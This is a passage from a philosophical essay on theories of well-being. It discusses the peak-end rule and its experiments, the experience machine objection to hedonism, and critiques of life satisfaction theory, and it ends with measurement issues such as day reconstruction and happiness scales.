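where v is a function that never decreases and v(0) = 0. The function v converts readings that only put moments in order into amounts that can be added, as when the summit's 6 became 15. The conversion is unnecessary if adding the same amount of instant utility to two episodes, for equally long, never changes which is better. We can then add up the readings themselves.

Valuing the parts of a day separately still allows for the effect of one part on another. If playing tennis in the morning tires someone, a strenuous walk that afternoon will feel worse, and her readings during the walk will be lower. But the scheme excludes the idea that order matters apart from how the moments feel, so anyone who thinks an improving life is better than a declining one made up of the same moments has to reject it.

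The scheme also gives an hour of a given feeling the same weight whenever it happens, and assumes that the person uses the scale in the same way throughout. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this assumption is unlikely to hold between her experiences as a baby and as an adult. They are more confident about the zero point, because people can recognise a neutral feeling much as they recognise water that feels neither hot nor cold.

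Total utility depends heavily on duration. If a drug brings ten minutes of pleasure followed by an hour of discomfort, the user gains overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than six times as intense as the discomfort. Kahneman and his co-authors suspect that some addicts who don't regret their addiction are overlooking how long the bad periods last.

### How memory departs from the sum

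According to the *peak-end rule*, the remembered utility of an episode is close to the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and how it felt at the end, rather than this sum. That average is 4 for the hike (from 6 and 2) and 3 for the novel. If the rule applies to days like these, the woman will remember the hike as better, although the novel would have given her 50% more happiness.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the highest and final ratings is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second. Across all the series, those two ratings accounted for 94 per cent of the variation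 in people's judgements, and duration added only 3 percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, but then kept it in the water for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15°C. Half the students had the short trial first. In both trials, all the students turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort, from 0 to 14. During the extra 30 seconds, their discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 points from about 8.3, so the water was still unpleasant.

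The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one. Seventeen of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end did so, compared with 5 of the other 11, as the peak-end rule would predict. When the experiment was repeated without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial. Anyone trying only to minimise pain would have chosen the shorter one.

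Some students may have been confused about the length of the trials, since six thought the longer one was shorter and nine noticed no difference. But students' choices correlated only weakly with their beliefs about length (0.16) and strongly with their beliefs about which trial was more uncomfortable overall (0.80). Most wrongly said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort. The researchers doubt that any student would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds to keep a hand in the slowly warming water.

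Experiments with other kinds of experience had the same result. Kahneman and colleagues report that people preferred to repeat ten seconds of loud noise followed by four seconds of quieter noise rather than the ten seconds alone. In another experiment, people watched pleasant and disturbing film clips that lasted about 45 seconds or about two minutes. Their later ratings correlated strongly with the average of peak and end (0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones), but hardly at all with duration once that average was taken into account.

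Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The examinations took between 4 and 69 minutes, yet duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with how patients later rated the whole procedure. The average of their discomfort at its peak and at the end had a correlation of 0.67 with those later ratings.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether doctors could use this to improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal examination or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the tube in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The extra minutes were uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer examination rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for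 the other group. Afterwards they rated the discomfort of the whole examination at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

The trial is good evidence that patients remember less discomfort after a milder ending, but less clear evidence for the peak-end rule. Average pain during the examination correlated at 0.56 with remembered discomfort, higher than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. If patients remembered the average, a mild extra minute would still make them remember less discomfort. They would be neglecting duration either way, but we can't tell from this trial how they judge the pain instead.

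The effect on behaviour was also less certain. Over about five years, 53 per cent of patients who had the longer examination returned for another, compared with 48 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, their reasons for the examination and the doctors' findings, patients who had the longer examination had 41 per cent higher odds of returning. The plausible range was wide, from 2 to 96 per cent.

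All these episodes were short, and people had little to do but sit through them. The researchers expect duration to matter when something lasts much longer than people expected, and they mention evidence that people also respond to how fast things are improving or getting worse. Studies of cold water and colonoscopies therefore don't show that a person will remember ten years of marriage by its best day and its last.

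### Whether to serve the experience or the memory

A doctor who can give patients a better memory of a painful examination by adding a mildly painful minute at the end has to decide whose wishes to follow. If she describes the extra minute beforehand, few patients will agree to it. If she asks patients who have been through both versions, most may well prefer the longer one. Their preference is based on first-hand experience, which usually counts in its favour, but their memory of the examination leaves out how long it lasted. The 1993 researchers raise this problem and suspect it has no straightforward answer.

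Kahneman described it as a conflict between an *experiencing self*, who lives through each moment, and a *remembering self*, who looks back and decides what to do next. In the cold-water experiment, 60 seconds in the water was better for the experiencing self, but the remembering self preferred 90.

The best case for siding with the experiencing self involves a man with severe amnesia, described by Kahneman and colleagues. He owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. Throwing out the faulty one would plainly do him good because the shocks hurt, but it would do him no good if only memory counted.

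Memory is a consideration on the other side. A man told Kahneman that a terrible screech at the end of a recording had ruined a whole symphony for him. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only his memory of the symphony, since he had already enjoyed nearly all of the music. Kahneman was right about the music the man had heard, but the man might reasonably feel that the memory matters too. It is what he has left, and he will think of it when he decides whether to play the recording again.

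A hedonist can give some weight to the man's complaint without abandoning total utility. His irritation when he remembers the symphony is an unpleasant experience, so it belongs in the sum. The later feelings of the doctor's patients count too. Suppose the extra minute reduces a patient's happiness by 2 units, but the better memory spares her 5 units of dread before her next examination. The longer version then gives her more happiness overall, even without counting any medical benefit of her coming back.

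Someone who sides with the remembering self will think this concedes too little, because it treats her rating of the past as only another cause of feelings. She may want her rating to count in its own right. One reason it might is that people have to plan their lives from memory, since nobody can consult every past moment. This explains why people rely on memory, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep a rating after learning that it left something out. Kahneman later put more weight on how people judge their lives, a change that *Happiness fast and slow* (2024) also describes.

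Siding with the experiencing self also doesn't settle who should decide. Kahneman and his co-authors thought their results weakened the argument that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. But they did not want to support paternalism, and thought the value of freedom and the danger of abuse of power were better reasons to resist it.

### When the sum is the right standard

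We can call the students' choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake only if we assume that their happiness was what mattered. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their analysis applies only where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard. They thought this was true of some outcomes but didn't claim it was true of all.

In *Back to Kahneman*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Read (2024) proposes that one requirement for this judgement is a *comprehensive* measure, meaning one that captures everything a person feels at each moment. This is difficult because people may rate only part of what they feel. A guest who rates her happiness at a party may report how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

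Read's other main requirement is *personal independence*, which an episode meets if it would add the same amount of happiness to any life without changing the rest of that life. Few episodes seem to meet it. Someone who goes on safari, for example, looks forward to it for months and shows people her photographs for years afterwards. We could count these effects as part of the episode, but there would always be more to include, until the episode covered her whole life. Read could not think of a real example that met the requirement, and suspects that the set of outcomes Kahneman had in mind may be very small or even empty.

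That conclusion seems too pessimistic for many ordinary choices. To compare two options, we need to know only how they differ, not how much each would add to any possible life. In the cold-water experiment, the longer trial mainly added 30 seconds of discomfort and left a slightly better memory of an afternoon in a laboratory. If the memory had no important effects later, the shorter trial was better for the students' happiness, even though nobody had measured the rest of their lives. But choices such as having a child or changing career affect so much of a person's life that Read is right to doubt whether we could learn much about which option is better by measuring a few episodes.

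Read also considers a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. According to legend, Vincent van Gogh struggled all his life to master painting and got almost no reward for it. He might have been less happy in total than someone with an unremarkable life. Yet given the choice, he might have preferred his own life to a happier one without painting.

A hedonist can say that van Gogh's work was enormously valuable to other people, and that he may have sacrificed his own well-being for it. She can therefore admire his life without calling it good for him. She would have to say the same if he had preferred that life for his own sake, which many people will find hard to accept. Like Plant's unhappy grass-counter, someone can want a life that does them little good. But painting seems worth wanting and counting grass does not, which is a reason to favour a list of goods over both a desire theory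 and hedonism.

### The case for hedonism

The simplest argument for hedonism comes from experience. A woman with a toothache can tell without any theory that the pain is bad for her, and pleasure seems good in the same direct way, whatever it leads to. This is true of the pleasure of solving a problem or helping a friend as well as the pleasure of eating. Hardly anyone denies that happiness is good in itself. But hedonists also claim that nothing else is, and these experiences are no evidence for that.

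Hedonists can support the stronger claim by imagining other goods without the pleasure they bring. If a friendship never gave either friend any pleasure, including comfort when things went wrong, it is hard to say what good it would do them. The hermit with unwanted friends is such a case. If the same is true of knowledge and achievement, they are good only for the happiness they bring. But people disagree about these cases, as they do about the painter who gets no pleasure from her masterpiece.

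Hedonism also avoids several problems that its rivals face. It implies that a stranger's recovery does you no good if you never hear about it, because it doesn't affect how you feel. A hedonist also only has to ask how much happiness friendship and health would each bring to weigh one against the other. But adaptation is a problem for hedonism. A woman who has learned to be content without schooling may be as happy as one who went to school. The hedonist then has to say that missing school did her no harm, unless it made her less happy in some way.

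One common objection is that some pleasures are evil. If a sadist enjoys hurting people, it may seem wrong to say that the enjoyment is good for him. A hedonist can reply that we are objecting to his actions and character, not to the claim that he benefits. Imagine someone alone in a universe, whose only pleasure comes from falsely believing that other people are suffering. Taking that pleasure away would help nobody and leave him with no pleasure. One can think that the pleasure benefits him and also that nobody has any reason to provide it. If both are true, hedonism is right about what is good for the sadist, but maximising everyone's happiness is the wrong aim.

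### The experience machine

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether you would connect yourself to a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. While connected, you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought that people should refuse, because they want to do things and not just to have the experience of doing them.

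The argument against hedonism can be put like this:

1. If only happiness is good for a person, and the machine would give her more happiness, connecting to it would be better for her.
2. Connecting to it would not be better for her.
3. So happiness is not the only thing that is good for a person.

The usual evidence for the second step is that most people say they would refuse. But they could refuse for other reasons, such as worrying that the machine will break down or thinking they have a duty to stay with their children. They may also have a *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that this bias best explains why people choose reality.

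In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine by mistake and could leave or stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to leave. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, only 13 per cent did. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to leave.

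If people cared only about contact with reality, almost everyone should have chosen to leave, even for prison. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether or not it is real. But this status quo bias can't explain every answer, because about half the students were willing to leave the only life they remembered when they had no reason to expect anything terrible outside. Some of them may have been curious or wanted to be millionaires. Others may have cared about reality, but not enough to go to prison for it.

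People might also have a good reason to stay where they are. *Experience machine experiments* cites Basil Smith's suggestion that they want to keep their existing relationships. A woman who refuses to leave the only husband she knows isn't necessarily biased. The paper investigates this and other possible causes with a survey that compared people's choices about the machine with differences between the people.

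In later experiments, Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the scenario altogether. In a version of Nozick's original scenario, 84 per cent of participants refused the machine. Weijers then described a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the changes, and who had been much happier in the machine. The stranger had to choose one for the rest of his life, and participants were almost evenly divided about which he should choose.

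This is a big change, and it suggests that refusals of the original machine are much weaker evidence about the value of reality than philosophers had assumed. But the result is awkward for hedonists too, because the stranger would clearly be happier in the machine, and nearly all participants should have chosen it if they cared only about his happiness. The scenario also changed several things at once, including whose life was at stake, so we can't attribute the whole difference to status quo bias.

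In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared people's willingness to connect to the machine with their willingness to take two pills, one that would give them only pleasant experiences and one that would improve how well they functioned. About 29 per cent would connect to the machine, about 53 per cent would take the experience pill, and a large majority would take the pill for better functioning. Part of what people dislike about the machine may therefore be the tank and the electrodes, or having to leave their ordinary lives. A pill also leaves its user among real people, so someone who values real relationships could consistently accept the experience pill and refuse the machine.

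These experiments measure what people would choose, and a hedonist can reply that people don't always choose what is best for them. Larger samples wouldn't remove this limitation. Some philosophers also think that trained philosophers judge such cases better than the public does, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses as the "expertise objection". But philosophers may be biased too, and many first encountered the machine as an argument against hedonism.

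The objection is stronger if nobody has to choose anything. Imagine that one woman writes novels, raises children and has friends who love her. A machine records everything she experiences and plays it back to a second woman, who has been in a tank since birth. The second woman also gets an extra moment of pleasure at the end. According to hedonism, her life is slightly better than the first woman's. Most people find this very hard to believe. Fear of change or of a faulty machine can't explain their reaction, because neither woman switches lives and the machine works perfectly.

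The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that hedonists should treat such intuitions as useful rather than accurate. People who care about real friends and real achievements for their own sake may well end up happier than people who think only about their own pleasure, so we would have good reason to keep caring about these things even if hedonism were true. This explains why we might have the intuition about the two women whether or not it is correct, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong. A person who trusts it should conclude that happiness is not the whole of her well-being, though she can't work out from the intuition how much happiness she should give up for the other parts.

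## Maximising life satisfaction

Suppose a painter gets little reward for her work and is often miserable. She would be happier as an accountant, but she thinks her life goes better as a painter. According to the life satisfaction theory, she can't be wrong about that, because her well-being consists in her own overall judgement of her life.

Plant rejects the theory, but in an early working paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, he uses a case like this to show why it appeals to people. In his other case, an elderly man looks back on years of student parties. He enjoyed them, they did him no lasting harm, and he was very satisfied with his life at the time. He has since become something of a puritan and now thinks those years went badly for him. The theory lets him revise his verdict, but it also needs a rule for choosing between the two verdicts, since he was judging his own life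 both times.

### Satisfaction that is informed and one's own

Sumner worked out the best-known version of the theory. *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner 1992) divides the classical utilitarians' argument for hedonism into three steps: welfare is the only thing desirable as an end, welfare consists in happiness, and happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Someone who thinks a happy life is one the person living it is satisfied with can accept all but the last step.

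*Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (Sumner, 1996) proposes a theory that ties welfare closely to "happiness or life satisfaction". On this theory, a person's own view of her life is authoritative, provided her satisfaction is *authentic*. According to *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025), authentic satisfaction must be informed, so it doesn't count if she would lose it on learning some further fact. It must also be autonomous, meaning that she came to it in the normal way and nobody manipulated her into it.

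The first condition deals with the deceived wife who gives her life 9 out of 10. Her life isn't going well if the truth would leave her deeply dissatisfied, but her rating still counts if she wouldn't much mind, because she decides how much her husband's fidelity matters. Without a condition like this, the theory would be very permissive. *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that a person can feel satisfied with his life while deluded about almost everything except whether he feels satisfied.

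Advocates of life satisfaction sometimes claim that it avoids the experience machine objection. It does so only with the information condition, since a machine that can produce any experience could also make its user judge that her life is perfect. But the condition also means that facts a person never learns can lower her well-being. Plant shows this by adapting Parfit's story of the sick stranger. You meet the man on a train and decide that you will be more satisfied with your life as a whole if he recovers. He dies and you never hear about it, yet on this view your life has gone worse. Parfit's remedy of counting only desires about one's own life may not exclude this one, since you have made the stranger's recovery part of how you judge your life.

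### The argument that the measure is democratic

Economists who want governments to maximise life satisfaction usually give a more political reason. Andrew Clark, Richard Layard and their co-authors argued in *The Origins of Happiness* (2018) that the measure is "democratic", because people assess their lives by whatever they consider important. Paul Frijters and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it makes individuals the highest authority on how their own lives are going. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on appraising policies by their effect on well-being uses life satisfaction as its main measure.

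This could be an argument about legitimacy, that governments should respect people's own aims whatever well-being consists in. It supports the life satisfaction theory only if it is instead an argument about well-being, that a life goes well for someone exactly when she thinks it does.

Calling the argument for maximising life satisfaction "democratic" overstates its strength as a claim about legitimacy, because a resident who rates her life 6 has not said what the government should do. The people in Fleurbaey and Schwandt's survey who put other goals first would presumably not want the government to maximise their scores.

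Other researchers defend life satisfaction on hedonist grounds, as a measure of how good people feel. Plant argues that this can't support the life satisfaction theory. If being satisfied with one's life is good because it feels good, every other pleasant feeling is good for the same reason and should count too. So the theory has to rest on the authority of the person's judgement, whatever feeling comes with it.

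### Whether anyone can add up a life

The philosopher Daniel Haybron doubts that most people have an overall judgement of their lives to give. A life contains many good and bad things that are hard to compare, and few people have a settled idea of how to combine them. Any overall judgement will therefore be largely arbitrary, even by the person's own standards.

Suppose a woman rates her work 4 out of 10, her family 9 and her health 7. If she weights them equally, her life scores 6.7. It scores 7.3 if family counts double, or 5.6 if work counts triple instead. She may have no view about which weights are right, and she may use different ones on a Monday than on a Saturday.

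Plant replies on the theory's behalf that its supporters should want this. If a person is the authority on her life, she can weigh its parts however she likes, and there is no correct procedure. That reply is good if she has decided how much each part matters, but less convincing if she hasn't and gives a number because an interviewer asked for one. In that case she hasn't exercised any authority, and someone trying to improve her well-being would be aiming to raise a score that might have been a point higher on another day.

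Haybron also objects that people who say they are satisfied may only mean that their lives are good enough. A man with a painful illness might think his life is going badly and still be satisfied with it, since things could be worse and he sees no point in complaining. He could then report high life satisfaction because his standards are low.

Plant considers several readings of this objection. The evidence is against the reading that people treat the question as pass or fail. Between 96 and 99 per cent of respondents answer life satisfaction questions on the scale from 0 to 10, and different scores predict different behaviour. For example, people who are more dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them later. If the objection is about the sick man, Plant thinks the theory rules him out as inconsistent, because he would be judging that his life is going well and badly at once.

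But the man is consistent, because he has made one judgement about how his life is going and another about whether to put up with it. The working paper's better answer is that the theory needs only the first judgement and can drop the word "satisfied". This saves the theory but creates a problem for the usual survey question, which asks how satisfied people are. The ladder of life is closer to what the theory requires, because it asks how good a life is.

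### The addict and the global desire theory

Some philosophers, including Valerie Tiberius, treat life satisfaction as a fourth kind of theory alongside Parfit's three. Plant argues that it is a desire theory that Parfit had already described.

This is the *global desire theory*, on which only global desires count. Parfit argued for it with the case of an addict who wakes up every morning wanting a drug and takes it at once. The craving is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and would become very painful only if the addict didn't fulfil it within an hour. If only global desires count, the addiction makes his life worse however many cravings he fulfils.

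Suikkanen (2011), in *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, spells out what judging one's life involves, in a way that makes the resemblance easier to see. (His subject is what makes a period of life a happy one, which he separates both from pleasant feelings and from well-being.) In a simple version, a person is happy to degree n if

1. she has an ideal plan for her life,
2. she has a moderately detailed idea of how her life has gone so far, and
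3. she judges that it matches the plan to degree n.

An ideal plan for one's life is much like a set of global desires, so judging how well a life matches the plan means judging how far those desires have been fulfilled. Plant asks how else a person could judge her life than by comparing it with how she wants it to go. In both theories, the person herself also decides what counts.

Haybron has suggested that desire theories differ from life satisfaction theories because getting what you want depends on the world, while being satisfied depends on thinking that you have got it. Plant answers that either kind of theory can depend on the world or on what you believe. The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends a desire theory on which believing that you are getting what you want is enough, and Sumner's information condition makes satisfaction depend partly on the facts.

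There may be other differences. A refugee could judge that her life is going well because it is going better than her brother's, without ever having wanted to do better than him. The woman who scored her work, family and health separately might get 5.6 using her own weights, then say 8 when asked about her life as a whole. The 8 could be an arithmetic mistake, but she may also have left something she cares about off the list, or misjudged how much her work matters to her, so the 5.6 isn't obviously the truer answer.

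Plant doesn't claim to have proved that the theories are identical, and his objections to life satisfaction don't require them to be. But if he is right that they are, someone who has rejected every desire theory can't turn to life satisfaction as an alternative.

### When only the person's mind has changed

If a person's judgement of their life determines their well-being, it can fall from the maximum to the minimum overnight although nothing has changed except their opinion. Plant calls this problem *whimsicality*. For example, a man might decide one day that the only thing that matters in his life is having studied some philosophy. He has, so he concludes that his life could not be going better. The next day he decides that the only thing that matters is being King of England, which he is not, and he concludes that his life could not be going worse.

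In his working paper, Plant put the same problem in terms of effort. If the life satisfaction theory is true, anyone who wants the best possible life need only decide that she already has it, and can stop looking for love or a better job. Plant says he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. A government that believed the theory might also give up trying to make people healthier or richer, and encourage them to think their lives were perfect instead. Hedonism and theories that list several goods don't have this consequence, because wishing for happiness or love isn't enough to get it.

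Pointing out that people rarely behave like this doesn't defend the theory, just as hedonists can't dismiss the experience machine by saying that nobody has built one. And if the theory were true, people would have good reason to start behaving this way.

Rules about how a person reaches her verdict don't help much either. The man knows all the relevant facts about philosophy and the monarchy, and nobody has manipulated him. We could require him to be consistent, or to hold values that don't conflict, but somebody who cares about only one thing will easily pass both tests. She could judge that her life is perfect because Paris is the capital of France. A theorist needs his own view of what makes a life go well to rule out that reason, and then the person is no longer the authority on how well her life is going. Bognar (2010) likewise argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's account of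 authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

A more promising defence is that people can't change their standards at will. Plant can tell an interviewer that his life is going perfectly, but he probably can't make himself believe it. Most of us have no more control over what we fundamentally want from life than over our smaller desires.

Plant raises two difficulties for the requirement that a person sincerely believe what she says about how her life is going. The first is that someone might sincerely believe her life goes well only because Paris is the capital of France, and her sincerity makes it no easier to accept that it does. The second is that people can have sincere beliefs they would rather not have. Plant imagines a gay man from a deeply religious family who wants to stop believing that his actions are wrong but can't. If that belief is authoritative, his life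 is going badly, yet he seems to be just the person who should be able to conclude that it is going well. Plant sees a dilemma here. If beliefs the man can't control determine his well-being, it is hard to see how he is the authority on it. But if they don't, he could choose his well-being on a whim.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because authority doesn't require control. A woman leaving a cinema is the authority on whether she liked the film, but she can't decide to have liked it. A life satisfaction theorist can treat her verdict on her life the same way. The theorist might also argue that the religious man's conviction should be excluded because he didn't form it autonomously. But everyone's upbringing shapes their standards, and it would be hard to say which upbringings count as manipulation.

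So the theory doesn't have to imply that people can have perfect well-being just by choosing to. It still implies that a sincere change of mind is enough to make a life good or ruin it. This seems right for the singer who came to love teaching. But suppose a knock on the head leaves a man sincerely convinced that only being king matters, while he stays as cheerful as ever, keeps his friends and enjoys his work. He now rates his life 0. It is very hard to believe that his well-being is as low as it could be, and limits on what people can choose to believe don't make that conclusion any more plausible.

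### Letting a better judge decide

One could replace the man's verdict with that of somebody steadier, such as a fully informed and rational version of himself. Philosophers also have reason to consider this because many people never judge their lives at all.

Fred Feldman describes Timmy, who is always busy with things he enjoys and never thinks about how his life is going. If well-being requires an actual judgement about one's life, Timmy has no well-being, because he makes no such judgement. If it depends on what he *would* say on reflection, his well-being may be very low, since reflection might depress him and lead him to think his life worthless. Feldman used the case against life satisfaction theories of happiness, but it is just as much a problem for life satisfaction theories of well-being.

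Suikkanen's solution is to separate the person who lives the life from the one who judges it. The judge is an idealised Timmy who knows what the actual Timmy likes, wants and values, and uses this knowledge to draw up the best plan for him. The judge can see that Timmy is better off not reflecting, so the plan leaves reflection out, and Timmy's life matches the plan well. Because the judge considers everything Timmy wants over the years, a whim on one morning would make little difference. The man with the sudden wish to be king would presumably get a sensible verdict too.

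But the painter was an appealing example because she decided for herself. Plant objects that a hypothetical judge is not the actual person, and may want things for her that she doesn't want. Suikkanen notes that a theorist could even give the judge knowledge of which lives are objectively good, so that a life spent counting blades of grass would fail however much the person liked it. The objective facts would then determine the verdict, and the theorist would in effect have adopted a list of goods. The less the judge knows, the more the earlier problems return.

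### Infants and animals

A dog can feel pain, but it almost certainly has no opinion about how its life is going as a whole. If well-being consists in such opinions, a dog has no well-being. Plant gives the example of an owner who feels cold and sets fire to his dog. On the life satisfaction theory, he has not made the dog worse off. The same would be true of a baby, or of an adult whose cognitive disability prevents her from judging her life. Their well-being would be undefined rather than zero.

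Sumner tried to avoid this by including every creature that can enjoy itself or suffer. But a dog that dislikes being burned has an attitude to the fire, not to its life. Judging a life seems to require a sense of oneself over time and a standard to compare that life with. Plant uses mirror recognition as a rough test of self-awareness. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed, while giant pandas and sea lions have failed. The test may underrate some species, since an animal that moves to new territory after a bad year for food must keep some record of how things have been going, even if it fails the mirror test. Still, keeping such a record falls well short of having a view about what a good life would be, and a newborn baby does neither.

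An idealised judge could assess the lives of creatures that can't do so themselves. Plant objects that a dog clever enough to judge its life would be a different creature with a different point of view, and that if we may invent judges, we could also ask what Mount Everest would think of the people climbing on it. Suikkanen's method partly answers this, because his judge bases a plan on what the actual creature likes and wants. The dog wants to get away from the fire, while Everest has no wants to base a plan on. But the dog's own desires then determine what is good for it, without any judgement of its life, so this is no longer a life satisfaction theory.

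A defender of the theory could instead apply it only to those who can assess their lives, and say that well-being consists in happiness for everyone else. This leads to a strange result as children grow up. A toddler's toothache is bad for her because it hurts. Once she is old enough to assess her life, an equally painful toothache is bad for her only if it lowers her assessment.

A more natural view would be that happiness is good for everyone and life satisfaction is a further good for those capable of it. Plant objects that one of our distant ancestors would then have been the first to have this further good, despite being barely more intelligent than its parents. This isn't a strong objection, because the ability to judge a life could have developed gradually, and hedonists also have to suppose that some creature was the first to feel pleasure.

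His other objections to the combined view are better. That view gives up the claim that only life satisfaction matters, so satisfaction scores alone can't be the ideal measure, and someone has to decide how much happiness a point of satisfaction is worth. It also counts happiness as good for the painter whether or not she thinks it is, which the theory's supporters set out to deny.

Defenders of the life satisfaction theory could still accept that nothing is good or bad for dogs and babies. People have been wrong before about whose interests count, and a surprising implication doesn't always refute a theory. Defenders can also reply that hedonism faces a similar objection, because it implies that nothing could be good or bad for a being that thinks about its life and has plans for it but feels neither pleasure nor pain. But that being is imaginary and few people have firm views about it,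 whereas nearly everyone is certain that burning a baby harms the baby. We would need a very strong independent case for the life satisfaction theory before giving up that belief, and the painter example doesn't provide one.

### Satisfaction as evidence

Plant asks whether someone's life goes well because she judges that it does, or whether she judges that it does because it is going well. He compares this with height. A tall man thinks he is tall because he is, and his height wouldn't change if he changed his mind. If judgements about lives are like this, they can be mistaken, but they can also be good evidence of how well those lives are going.

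Haybron observes that philosophical theories of well-being tend to agree broadly about which lives are better, so a reliable sign of well-being on one theory may also serve on another. For example, a woman who rates her life 3 out of 10 usually has reasons, such as illness, debt or loneliness. A hedonist will count these as bad because of how they feel, and a desire theorist because she wants to be rid of them. Life satisfaction is also quick to measure. Plant estimates that the life satisfaction question takes 30 seconds or less, while it takes about 40 minutes to lead someone through the episodes of the previous day and have them rate their feelings in each.

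He recommends using satisfaction scores for now while looking for a better measure. Which measure would be better depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist wants a fuller record of how people feel, since their feelings about their lives as a whole are only some of their feelings. If wellbeing instead consists of a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, it would be a surprising coincidence for life satisfaction to be the ideal measure of them.

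It matters whether a satisfaction score is only evidence of well-being or a measure of well-being itself. Suppose a campaign persuades 10,000 people in a town to expect less from life. Their average score rises from 6 to 8, while their health, friendships and moods stay the same. If well-being consists in life satisfaction, and the residents adopted their new standards freely and with full information, the campaign has produced 20,000 points of well-being. If the scores are only evidence, the campaign has mostly made them harder to interpret, because the rise came from lower expectations. A hedonist would count it as a real benefit if the residents also began to worry less, but that would show up in their moods.

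The woman choosing between the two jobs can use her expected satisfaction in the same way. If she thinks she would rate her life higher with the $140,000 job, she can ask why. Paying off her debts would be a good reason on almost any theory of wellbeing. If the only reason is that she has always pictured a successful life as including a large salary, she has learned more about her standards than about which job is better for her. A baby can't rate its life, so a parent choosing a nursery has to go by how the child sleeps, eats and plays.

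## Measuring the targets, and finding where they disagree

Anyone who uses satisfaction scores as evidence of happiness needs a separate measure of happiness to check them against. The most direct method is *experience sampling*, in which a phone signals at random moments and the person reports how she feels right then, for instance from "very bad" to "very good". An activity that fills a quarter of her waking day receives about a quarter of the signals, so a simple average of her answers weights each activity by the time she spends on it. The method hardly relies on memory, but it interrupts people, and they may ignore the phone during the best and worst moments.

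The *day reconstruction method*, which Kahneman, Krueger and others introduced in 2004, is less intrusive. The person divides the previous day into episodes, notes what she was doing and with whom, and rates several feelings in each from 0 to 6. Researchers subtract her average negative feeling from her average positive one to get a score a for each episode, then weight it by the episode's length t:

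happiness over the day = Σ tᵢaᵢ / Σ tᵢ.

Suppose she spends 8 hours at work at 2.5, 2 hours with friends at 4 and 6 hours on other things at 3. Her average is 46/16, or about 2.9. Swapping an hour of work for an hour with friends would raise it by about 0.09.

Krueger and Schkade had 229 women complete a day reconstruction and answer a life satisfaction question, then do both again two weeks later. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for average feelings. Both measures therefore contain a good deal of noise, or reflect changes that last only days.

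Respondents also interpret the satisfaction question in different ways. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people what they had in mind when they answered common well-being questions. According to UCLA Anderson Review, no wording reliably made people think of the same time period, and many included their family's well-being however the researchers phrased the question. Some respondents use only a few numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that less educated people do this more often, and that it has led researchers to underestimate how much education and income raise life satisfaction.

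### What maximising needs from the numbers

A person choosing between two jobs for herself only needs to know which would score higher, but someone dividing a budget between people also needs to know how large each gain is. Suppose one programme would raise one person's life satisfaction from 2 to 4, and another would raise three people's from 7 to 8. The first adds 2 points and the second adds 3. But if each step on the lower half of the scale is worth 1.5 units of satisfaction and each step on the upper half is worth 0.5, the first adds 3 units and the second only 1.5.

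The comparison also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. If a programme saves lives, its evaluators need to know which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

### How relabelling can reverse a ranking

Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in a second town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if an 8 stands for 10 units, while a 3 still stands for 3 and a 6 for 6, the second town's average rises to 6.5 and the ranking reverses. Both scorings keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers alone which scoring is right.

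The economists Bond and Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that this problem affects nearly all comparisons of average happiness. They use happiness, life satisfaction and utility interchangeably. Their 2016 draft has an example in which the ranking looks secure.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

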